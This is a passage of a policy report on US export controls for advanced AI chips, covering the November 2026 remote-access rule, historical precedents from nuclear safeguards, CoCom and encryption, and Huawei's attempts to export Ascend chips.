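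The rule regulates the chips and doesn't declare that renting computing power is an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is in one of those places. The data center can be in any foreign country.

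"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to classify chips. That equals about 750 H100s, or a little over 570 of the most powerful chips BIS has been willing to consider for China since January 2026, which score just under 21,000 each. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a license to serve a model to a modest number of users, but training a frontier model takes hundreds of times as many.

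Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of linked data centers that share work as one. How BIS decides which sites are linked will matter a lot to cloud companies with many small sites.

The requirement also covers later changes in use. If a Thai operator imports chips to serve local hospitals and then starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a license at that point, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Operators that already had such customers have from November 19, 2026, to February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, so an operator may need to know what a Chinese customer is using the chips for as well as who it is.

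The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final users are. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other senior officials. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if monthly reports go to BIS (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

BIS used the same rule to formally repeal most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its controls on model weights. It kept the framework's worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule, so US law can still apply to advanced chips made in Taiwan, wherever they are sold.

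The customer checks may be the most important part for spreading American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. This duty has a narrower purpose than the identity checks in President Biden's revoked 2023 order, because it concerns ties to embargoed countries. But it also applies to foreign operators. For example, a German cloud company with Nvidia chips has to follow it even though Germany never agreed to it.

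That duty is harder to enforce against a German company because BIS can't easily inspect its records. BIS can cut the company off from American technology, and the rule lists further penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat of a cutoff works as long as the company wants more American chips. The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data center projects "contestable". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

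### Early effects on Chinese developers

The first reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers, though its effect is hard to separate from other pressures. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported on November 26 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 and had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. One source said the rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later.

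Z.ai was already late when the rule took effect. The same source blamed this partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai still launched a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says it performs as well as models about three to four times its size. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible delay for Chinese models at up to nine months, but attributes it to a combination of pressures, including the crackdown on distillation.

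The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip also fell, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and data centers in Asia began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. We would expect both changes if Chinese companies had been renting a lot of computing power, though prices can also fall because new chips come online. This happened well before the February deadline for existing customers, so the reports mostly describe what companies expected.

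### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule has no effect on chips that never leave the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent those unless some other law forbids it.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government directly control remote access to chips, wherever they are. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law by early December. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure headed for the defense bill, also addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers. A later administration could drop a BIS rule, or an advisory opinion like the one from 2009, more easily than it could drop controls set by statute.

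### Selling chips or running them

Which of these tools Washington can use depends on the form of export. The table compares foreign buyers that own and run their chips with American companies that run chips abroad or in the United States.

| What Washington wants to do | Buyer runs its own chips | American company runs them abroad | Customer logs in to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Buyer's reports, inspections, location signals | Operator's inventory, with the same checks as a backup | They are on US soil |
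| Identify the users | Buyer's records, if it shares them | Operator's customer checks | Operator's customer checks |
| Stop one user | Ask the buyer, or threaten to withhold new chips | Order the operator to suspend the account | Order the operator to suspend the account |

An American operator is easier to supervise. It can suspend one customer without cutting off the others, and BIS doesn't have to send anyone abroad. But the operator has to know who the customer is. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in June 2026, so it shut off two models for everyone. An operator also may not want to look too closely at who owns a profitable customer, though US fines give it a reason to.

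The November rule writes this preference into law. An Indonesian company that wants to run advanced chips in Jakarta now needs a license, while Microsoft can bring in the same chips for its own data center there if the monthly reports are in order. This is sensible if the aim is to know who uses the chips, but an Indonesian official who wants local companies to control the country's computing power will see it as favoring American competitors. Malaysia's prime minister has already ruled out conditions that would block Chinese investment.

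Buyers who resist American operators could still accept more checks on their own chips. G42 is testing a system to show American officials who uses its chips, and Malaysia requires permits for re-exports. A Malaysian agency can visit a data center in Johor much more often than one American officer can. Washington would then rely on Malaysia to catch violations by companies that Malaysia wants to attract. The threat of import restrictions is meant to keep Malaysia diligent.

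If Washington ever got a buyer country to promise to pass an AI law, it could easily check whether the law had passed, because statutes are public. It would be harder to respond if the government later repealed the law or stopped enforcing it. Washington could suspend an American-run cloud service, but that would punish the hospitals and schools using it for their government's decision. It would also give every other buyer a stronger reason to insist on owning its chips.

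## What happened when earlier exports carried conditions: nuclear technology, Cold War computers and encryption

The oldest chip deal dates from 2024, so it is too early to tell whether buyers will keep their promises once they have the chips. The United States began attaching conditions to exports of nuclear technology, computers and encryption software decades earlier, so those buyers have had time to comply, bargain or look for other suppliers.

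### Nuclear reactors and safeguards

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries and proposed an international body to monitor its use. *Why the United States Should Remain Engaged on Nuclear Power* (Bowen, 2020) traces the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to this initiative, known as Atoms for Peace. Inspectors from the IAEA, founded in 1957, check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament.

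A 1957 National Security Council report predicted that American "pre-eminence" in nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that keep nuclear material out of weapons. Miller quotes the report in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017).

The early conditions on nuclear exports were weak. Canada helped India build a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India assured both governments that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but never put it under international safeguards. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

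Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Until then, a buyer could limit inspections to the sites that used American technology. The act required new cooperation agreements to put safeguards on all nuclear material in the buyer's country, whoever had supplied it. This requirement is the closest precedent for using compute exports to change a country's AI rules. A similar condition on chip exports would require the buyer's government to apply its safety tests to every frontier developer on its territory, including those that use Chinese hardware.

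India refused, so the United States stopped supplying fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, and France took over in the early 1980s. The condition was therefore of limited use until other suppliers adopted it too. Washington pressed for this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and six other countries, including the Soviet Union, had founded after India's nuclear test. The group agreed to the condition in 1992, 14 years after Congress passed the act. Another American rule, which covers unlisted goods headed for a weapons program, also took 14 years to get into the group's guidelines, from 1990 to 2004.

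The group has also made exceptions. In 2008 it exempted India at the request of the United States, although India had nuclear weapons and still kept some facilities closed to inspectors.

The United States sets its own terms in agreements under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, and some of them apply long after the sale. If a country's reactor uses American fuel or major American parts, the country needs American consent to reprocess the spent fuel, the step that separates out plutonium. The November 2026 rule on renting out AI chips also applies after the sale.

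Reactor owners also stay dependent on suppliers for fuel. Miller counted only 12 countries that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power programs, so at least 19 had to import them. Eleven of the 12 producers belonged to the Suppliers Group. A typical reactor needs new fuel every 18 to 24 months. AI chips need no fuel, so a cut-off would affect a data center more slowly.

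### Did civilian exports spread weapons?

Exports can also make a buyer better able to break the conditions. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk.

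Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion by studying power reactors instead of agreements. By his count, 28 countries operated or started building power reactors and never sought nuclear weapons. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) sought weapons after starting an energy program, and he considers Iran a doubtful case. Countries with energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them.

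He suggests two reasons. A public energy program attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and a country that imports its fuel has more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s, for example, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy technology for making bomb material and said it was for their energy programs. In each case the United States blocked the sale or tightened the safeguards, at least in part.

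The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, which counts as civilian help but not as part of an energy program. Safeguards seem to have worked better on large, visible plants that needed foreign fuel than on small reactors and training. A large AI cluster is more like the power plant, since it is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on imported parts. Engineers who have learned to train models on it are more like nuclear scientists, because no license condition can take back their knowledge.

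Suppliers may also hesitate to enforce their terms. In later work, Fuhrmann found that countries gave nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons: to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies, and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. A government that sells for these reasons won't want to punish the buyer. The United States eased chip controls on the United Arab Emirates partly because the Emirates supported it against Iran, which suggests that the same motives now affect AI exports.

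### The Emirati promise and the Saudi deal

The UAE went furthest in accepting American nuclear terms. In a 2009 agreement, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two ways to make material for a bomb. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), no country had accepted this obligation in an American agreement of this type before. If the UAE broke the obligation, the United States could end the cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. Before receiving American exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

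But the UAE had already announced in March 2008 that it wouldn't enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The agreement turned this policy into a legal duty, which made it harder to reverse. G42 had likewise begun removing its Chinese equipment before it reached its deal with Microsoft.

According to the Arms Control Association, critics pointed out at the time that the restriction didn't apply to other potential suppliers, such as France. The South Korean company Kepco ultimately built the reactors. Kepco's design contained so much American technology that the UAE needed an agreement with Washington anyway, as The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) explains. The United States has similar leverage over chips made in Taiwan.

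American officials hoped the Emirati agreement would become a model for the region. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain had made similar preliminary pledges in 2008, and Taiwan accepted a binding promise in 2014. But the Pakistani newspaper Dawn has reported that other countries resisted giving up enrichment forever.

Saudi Arabia held out for better terms in talks that lasted through Trump's first presidency and Biden's, according to de Guzman's *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026). The agreement announced in July 2026 gives the kingdom a path to enriching uranium to as much as 20 percent and doesn't require the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which opposes the deal, says a substitute inspection arrangement appears to cover only sites where the two countries work together.

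Saudi enrichment would still depend on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026. Trump has also insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the text of the agreement does not require this.

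By then the United States had lost much of its share of the nuclear export market. Between 1994 and 2008 its share of world exports of reactors and reactor parts fell from 11 to 7 percent, and its share of nuclear fuel exports fell from 29 to 10 percent. In 2020 Russia accounted for two-thirds of the exported nuclear plants under construction (Nakano 2020). Bowen saw little reason for a country to accept stricter terms from Washington than from other suppliers if Washington had nothing valuable to offer.

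*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) warned that Russia and China attached fewer conditions to their sales, and advised Washington not to insist on the Emirati terms everywhere. *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance* (Brennan, 2025) said the Trump administration was considering letting Saudi Arabia enrich uranium in order to compete with China. Competition therefore weakened Washington's position, but people involved in a US nuclear export program told Brennan that some countries still preferred American suppliers to cheaper Russian and Chinese ones.

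The Saudi terms could also undo the Emirati ones. Under the 2009 agreement, the UAE's terms will be no less favorable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. Brennan notes that the UAE can therefore renegotiate if a neighbor gets a better deal. The published terms of the Gulf chip deals include no such clause, but governments in the region can still compare their terms and ask for better ones.

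Rules that suppliers adopted together have lasted better. The Suppliers Group still requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, with an exception for India, even though the United States now sells few reactors. Miller wrote that Washington kept a pivotal role in setting the group's rules after losing much of its market share.

Conditions on AI compute have one advantage over those on nuclear technology, because supply is more concentrated. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But the nuclear suppliers agreed on what they were trying to prevent, most buyers had renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, and inspectors could weigh uranium. Governments have no treaty that defines a dangerous AI model, and inspectors can't tell what a developer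 has trained on chips by counting them.

### CoCom and the neutral countries

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal group of Western countries that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of controlled goods, and each could veto another member's request for an exception.

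Neutral countries were a gap in CoCom's controls, because a company in Vienna or Stockholm could buy an American computer and resell it to Moscow. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act gave their governments a reason to stop this. If a country outside CoCom adopted comparable controls, the United States would treat exports to it much like exports to a member, with fewer licenses required and shorter waits.

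Several governments accepted the offer. Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting Western technology in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s the United States also recognized Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland as cooperating with CoCom. Companies in these places needed American parts, and the Soviet Union had nothing as good to sell them. The governments could also accept the terms without joining NATO or formally giving up neutrality.

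Countries such as Sweden changed their own export rules to get American technology. Sweden had to control what left the country, but it could otherwise regulate computers at home as it liked.

American officials didn't always provide the rewards Congress intended. The Export Administration Act required the president to certify countries, including CoCom members, whose export controls were good enough. American companies could then sell those countries almost anything without restriction. But according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the executive branch hadn't certified any country.

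Congress also required officials to consider whether a control still worked. If the Soviet bloc could get a comparable product elsewhere, the United States generally couldn't keep a national security control that other countries didn't share. This test was known as "foreign availability". The National Academies define it as requiring enough supply to meet an adversary's military needs, so a few smuggled or homemade machines weren't enough to end a control.

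In 1987 the public learned that companies in two member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress threatened to ban Toshiba's products, and within months Japan increased its criminal penalties for illegal exports. Losing American customers was a bigger threat to Japan than losing American technology. The US government's November 2026 rule on AI chips contains a similar threat of import restrictions.

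Many of Washington's current requests resemble CoCom's. Malaysia's permits for re-exporting AI chips and its promise to align with American export controls are similar to the terms Austria and Sweden accepted. Washington has also applied the bargain behind section 5(k) to the Netherlands. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, BIS claimed authority over machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls.

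CoCom also depended on a common enemy. Its members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 1996, 33 countries approved a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (1998). Russia is a member, and CSIS notes that it can block proposals alone. A new or revised control takes three years on average, and by then an AI chip may be near the end of its useful life.

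Even neutral Sweden had good reason to fear the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but not all of today's chip buyers share Washington's view of the threat from China. Malaysia, for example, wants Chinese investment.

### India's Cray and the four tiers

In the 1980s a few American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and the two governments agreed to coordinate export terms. India wanted to buy one from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. In 1987, after long negotiations, they approved a less powerful model than India had requested.

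India agreed to use the machine for weather and agricultural research, to keep weapons researchers away from it, and to allow on-site monitoring. These terms resemble the customer checks and access rules that BIS now sets for data centers. As far as outsiders know, India complied with the terms. A single machine in one building was easy to monitor, and the forecasters had no need to break the rules.

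But the terms did not affect the rest of India's computing. A plan to sell a second Cray, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through over similar worries. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build supercomputers in India, and in 1991 the center introduced the PARAM 8000.

The PARAM 8000 divided its work among many small processors from the British company Inmos. A later model, the PARAM 10000, used processors from the American company Sun. India no longer needed an American supercomputer, but it still depended on foreign chips. It could buy them because the strictest controls applied to finished supercomputers, while the parts were on open sale.

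The United States now controls the AI chips themselves, and very few companies can make them. An Indian company can still link weaker chips, but matching a cluster of Nvidia's best would take more chips, more electricity and a lot of engineering. India's success with PARAM is therefore weaker evidence that buyers can get around today's chip controls than it first appears.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced new export controls on computers that sorted countries into four tiers. American companies could sell any computer without a license to the first tier, mainly close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe. Sales to the second tier, which included South Korea and much of Latin America, needed no license for computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second).

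The third tier included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but military buyers were limited to 2,000. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, could get almost nothing. The AI Diffusion Framework later sorted countries into tiers for AI chip exports in much the same way.

The seller had to judge whether a buyer in the third tier was civilian. IBM's Russian subsidiary sold computers that went to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

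The speed limits soon became outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as so fast that the US government classed it as a weapon. By early 2002 the government had raised the limit for the third tier to 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. A buyer could still link many permitted computers into a more powerful system, as India had done with processors.

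Limits on AI chips can become outdated in the same way. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300 on BIS's measure of processing performance, enough for the most tightly controlled category. Newer rules, such as November's limit on renting to Chinese companies, deal better with linked machines. Officials will still have to raise such limits as the technology improves, or they will end up regulating ordinary businesses.

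The four tiers mostly limited what a country could buy and did little to spread American rules. A government in the third tier couldn't move to the second by passing a particular law, so it had little reason to change its laws.

### Encryption with a spare key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are safer because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the mid-1990s, American companies could usually export products with keys of at most 40 bits, although Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. American companies led the software market, but the mathematics of encryption was public and programmers in many countries could use it.

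In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to developing products with key recovery. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Under key recovery, a third party keeps a copy of the user's key or a way to reconstruct it, and police or intelligence agencies can get it with legal authority. The administration wanted key recovery to become the international norm and appointed an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade other governments.

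President Clinton also exempted encryption from the foreign availability test. The Secretary of Commerce could consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products, but didn't have to. This let the administration keep its controls even if similar products were easy to get elsewhere.

Foreign buyers often had alternatives to American encryption products. A survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States by June 1999. Not all were strong or well made, but a German bank that wanted good encryption without key recovery could find it. If the bank bought the American product instead, it would have to trust a third party with access to its customers' secrets and would gain nothing it couldn't buy elsewhere.

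Software was also easy to copy. American export rules didn't cover printed books, so the developers of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and produced a legal international version.

Few governments helped promote key recovery. In March 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that let each member decide whether to adopt it. France seemed a likely ally because it had long restricted encryption at home, but it loosened its rules in 1999. The 56-bit products were also losing their appeal. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days.

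At the end of 1998 the US government let companies export 56-bit encryption products without a key recovery plan. In January 2000 it allowed them to export mass-market encryption products of any strength to almost every country after a technical review. By then, key recovery had not become an international norm.

The administration's case was also weak because it was asking foreigners to accept key recovery, which Congress never made compulsory in the United States. American officials would have the same problem today if they asked foreigners to accept safety tests for frontier AI models.

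Encryption is a better precedent for open-weight models than for AI chips. Open-weight models are as easy to copy as encryption code, which could be scanned from a printed book, but chips can't be copied that way.

Buyers may dislike some conditions on chips for the same reason they disliked key recovery. If a tracking system shows American officials who uses a data center, an Indonesian ministry may see it as a way for a foreign government to watch its work. Such a system will probably be easier to sell if it reports only where the chips are, or if a local agency keeps the customer records.

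### When the terms held

The table compares the four cases.

| Export | Who could supply it | Main condition | What buyers did | Fit with AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Mainly the United States at first; several countries later | Safeguards on all nuclear material | Most accepted; India refused; few gave up enrichment for good | Good for large clusters, but chips need no fuel and AI has no similar treaty |
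| Goods under CoCom | The United States and its allies | Export controls like CoCom's | Several neutral countries adopted them | Good for re-export rules, poor for AI laws |
| Supercomputers | The United States and Japan | Limits on use, users and speed | India accepted the terms for one machine and built others | Good for supervising a data center, but chips are harder to replace |
| Encryption | Companies in many countries | Plans for key recovery | Most used products without it | Good for open-weight models, poor for chips |

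Buyers generally kept to an exporter's conditions when they couldn't get something as good elsewhere on easier terms. That usually required several supplier countries to act together, because even a dominant exporter eventually faced competition. France weakened the American safeguards rule within a few years by supplying fuel for Tarapur, and the rule became much harder to avoid once France and the other suppliers had adopted it.

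Conditions also worked better when buyers found them tolerable. The UAE had already decided against enrichment, and Sweden could control re-exports without giving up much. But key recovery made encryption products less attractive to their users, so switching suppliers was worth a small inconvenience.

The main AI security requirements meet these conditions fairly well for now. An operator can guard a building, count its chips and screen its customers without making the service much worse for a hospital or a bank. National AI laws are a harder case. The safeguards rule of 1978 shows that suppliers can use exports to impose a rule on a whole country. But an AI version would probably need the support of the other key supplier countries, as it would have under the Secure Chips Agreement. The nuclear suppliers took 14 years to agree on their rule, even though they started with an American law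 and a treaty that most countries had already joined.

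## Whether buyers can turn to China instead

In earlier export regimes, conditions tended to fail once buyers could get something as good elsewhere on easier terms. China is the only country likely to make such an offer for AI compute soon. Chinese companies have exported few AI chips so far, if any, but even a modest supply could take away much of Washington's leverage.

### Why a small rival matters

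The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that both sides gain from trade, but one usually needs it more, and the other can take advantage of that. He studied Nazi Germany's trade with its neighbors. In the 1930s, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Germany worked to become southeastern Europe's only market for farm products and only source of industrial goods. Germany traded with several of these countries, so it could manage without any one of them.

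*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this idea mathematically. A dominant state threatens to withhold something a foreign buyer needs. The buyer gives in only if doing so would hurt it less than losing the supply, so the damage from a cut-off limits what the dominant state can demand. If American leverage shrank, Washington would therefore probably lose its chance of getting AI laws well before it lost less burdensome concessions such as customer checks.

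To see how the damage depends on the supplier's share, suppose a country buys AI chips from several suppliers and can partly replace one company's chips with another's. Trade economists often write the cost of a given amount of computing as

*P* = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub><sup>1−σ</sup> + …)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Here *p* is each supplier's price, *a* reflects how useful its chips are to the buyer, and σ > 1 measures how easily one supplier's chips replace another's. Each supplier's share of the country's spending equals its term's share of the sum in brackets. If a supplier with share *s* stops selling, the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* times its former size, so the cost is multiplied by (1 − *s*)<sup>−1/(σ−1)</sup>.

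With σ = 5, losing a supplier with half the market raises the cost by about 19 percent. If the supplier's share is 80 percent, the increase is 50 percent, and at 95 percent it is 111 percent.

| Share of the supplier that stops selling | Cost increase if chips are hard to replace (σ = 2) | Cost increase at σ = 5 | Cost increase if chips are easy to replace (σ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 19% | 8% |
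| 80% | 400% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 900% | 78% | 29% |
| 95% | 1,900% | 111% | 39% |
| 99% | 9,900% | 216% | 67% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI chips. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace, in their own calculations. A ministry whose software runs only on CUDA is probably closer to the left column, while a cloud company with good engineers is probably closer to the right.

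Suppose American suppliers have 99 percent of a country's market and Chinese companies then take nine points from them. At σ = 5, the cost of an American cut-off falls from 216 to 78 percent. If the American suppliers lost another ten points, it would fall only to 50 percent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) make the same point about banking in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, arguing that a Chinese alternative with just 10 percent of the world market would let a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure that Washington can now apply. Russia began building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones after 2014, which they think helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a fairly muted effect.

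The formula is limited because it assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants without raising their prices. A country that gets a tenth of its chips from Huawei is safe from an American cut-off only if Huawei can also supply the other nine-tenths. American leverage over AI chips therefore depends on China's spare production as well as its market share.

Clayton and colleagues also conclude that a hegemon can gain by limiting its own power. If buyers trust it not to make excessive demands, fewer will pay for an inferior alternative, and the hegemon keeps its large share. Their argument supports the supply guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski proposed after Washington cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

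### What Huawei can produce

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Eric Xu, one of its top executives, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This may well be true, but Nvidia can't sell its best chips there directly, so foreign buyers can learn little from the claim about how the two companies' chips compare.

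Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. According to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), an order of about 2,000 Ascends, most of them from the top-end 950 series, would have roughly the training capability of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. That is roughly four to ten Ascends per Nvidia chip.

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and says each generation will double the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) adds that the 980 is due in 2029. Three doublings would increase computing power eightfold, but Nvidia will also release better chips in that time. Huawei is also working on connecting more chips, and says that up to 100,000 Ascends will soon be able to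 work as one cluster. This approach takes more electricity and equipment to get the same result.

Memory is another obstacle. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside it, or it sits idle much of the time for lack of data. US export controls prevent Huawei from buying the latest AI memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea or Micron of the United States. The Ascend 950 chips are Huawei's first AI chips to use memory it designed itself, but the company has said little about how much of it can be made.

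Customers in China already want more chips than Huawei can supply. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its older Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the newer 950DT by 60 percent, blaming scarce components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to reach as much as 646 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) a year by 2030.

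American exports may ease this shortage. The US government approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved chips may not have been delivered, but each American chip that Tencent installs could leave Huawei with several Ascends to sell abroad. Selling to China could therefore weaken US leverage over Egypt or Malaysia.

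### Bids, plans and actual exports

As of late August 2026, nobody had confirmed any exports of Huawei's Ascend chips, though the company had been trying to sell them abroad for more than a year. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips. It offered only its second-best model, because it couldn't make enough of the better 910C.

| Market | What Huawei offered or considered | What followed |
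|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | A couple of thousand older chips | No completed deal |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Considering using Ascend chips there | No announced sale |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 chips, with a 12-month build | Egypt announced a large data center with Nvidia technology |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C chips for a national AI project | The government is preparing one American and one Chinese system |
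| Foreign cloud customers, November 2026 | Ascend 950 clusters over a network | Available since November 30 |

Deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America is only an intention, according to the head of Huawei's cloud business in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Huawei made a more detailed bid in Egypt, offering the government 1,408 of its best chips for a training cloud and another 600 for two clusters that would run finished models. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on September 1. After Xi left, an Egyptian minister met an American consortium, and Egypt soon announced a 200-megawatt data center worth $1 billion, according to Lee (2026) in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*.

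A billion dollars wouldn't fill a site of that size. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so a billion would buy 20,000 to 33,000 chips, which need well under 60 megawatts. That would still be far more computing power than Huawei had offered. Egypt may have got a better American offer because of a Chinese bid to supply very few chips. A credible rival can therefore weaken Washington's bargaining position before delivering anything, because American officials start competing for the contract when they might otherwise have asked for concessions.

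Malaysia has gone further toward using Chinese technology. In September it was leaning toward the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (almost $500 million). Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. In 2025 the Trump administration had warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Malaysia has good reason to take this warning seriously, because its data center industry depends on Nvidia.

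In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked him to include American companies in the project. Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (December 9, 2026) reports that Malaysia's government is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. Washington's pressure apparently got American companies into the project without keeping Chinese companies out. If the Chinese system uses Ascend chips, it could become Huawei's first confirmed sale to a foreign government.

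Remote access is the only kind of Chinese AI compute export that has clearly begun. Huawei's cloud business has offered Ascend 950 clusters for rent to foreign customers since November 30, two months after it first offered them to customers in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that earlier that month, Huawei and several other Chinese companies opened a $150 million cluster of Ascend 950DT chips on China's southern coast to serve foreign customers.

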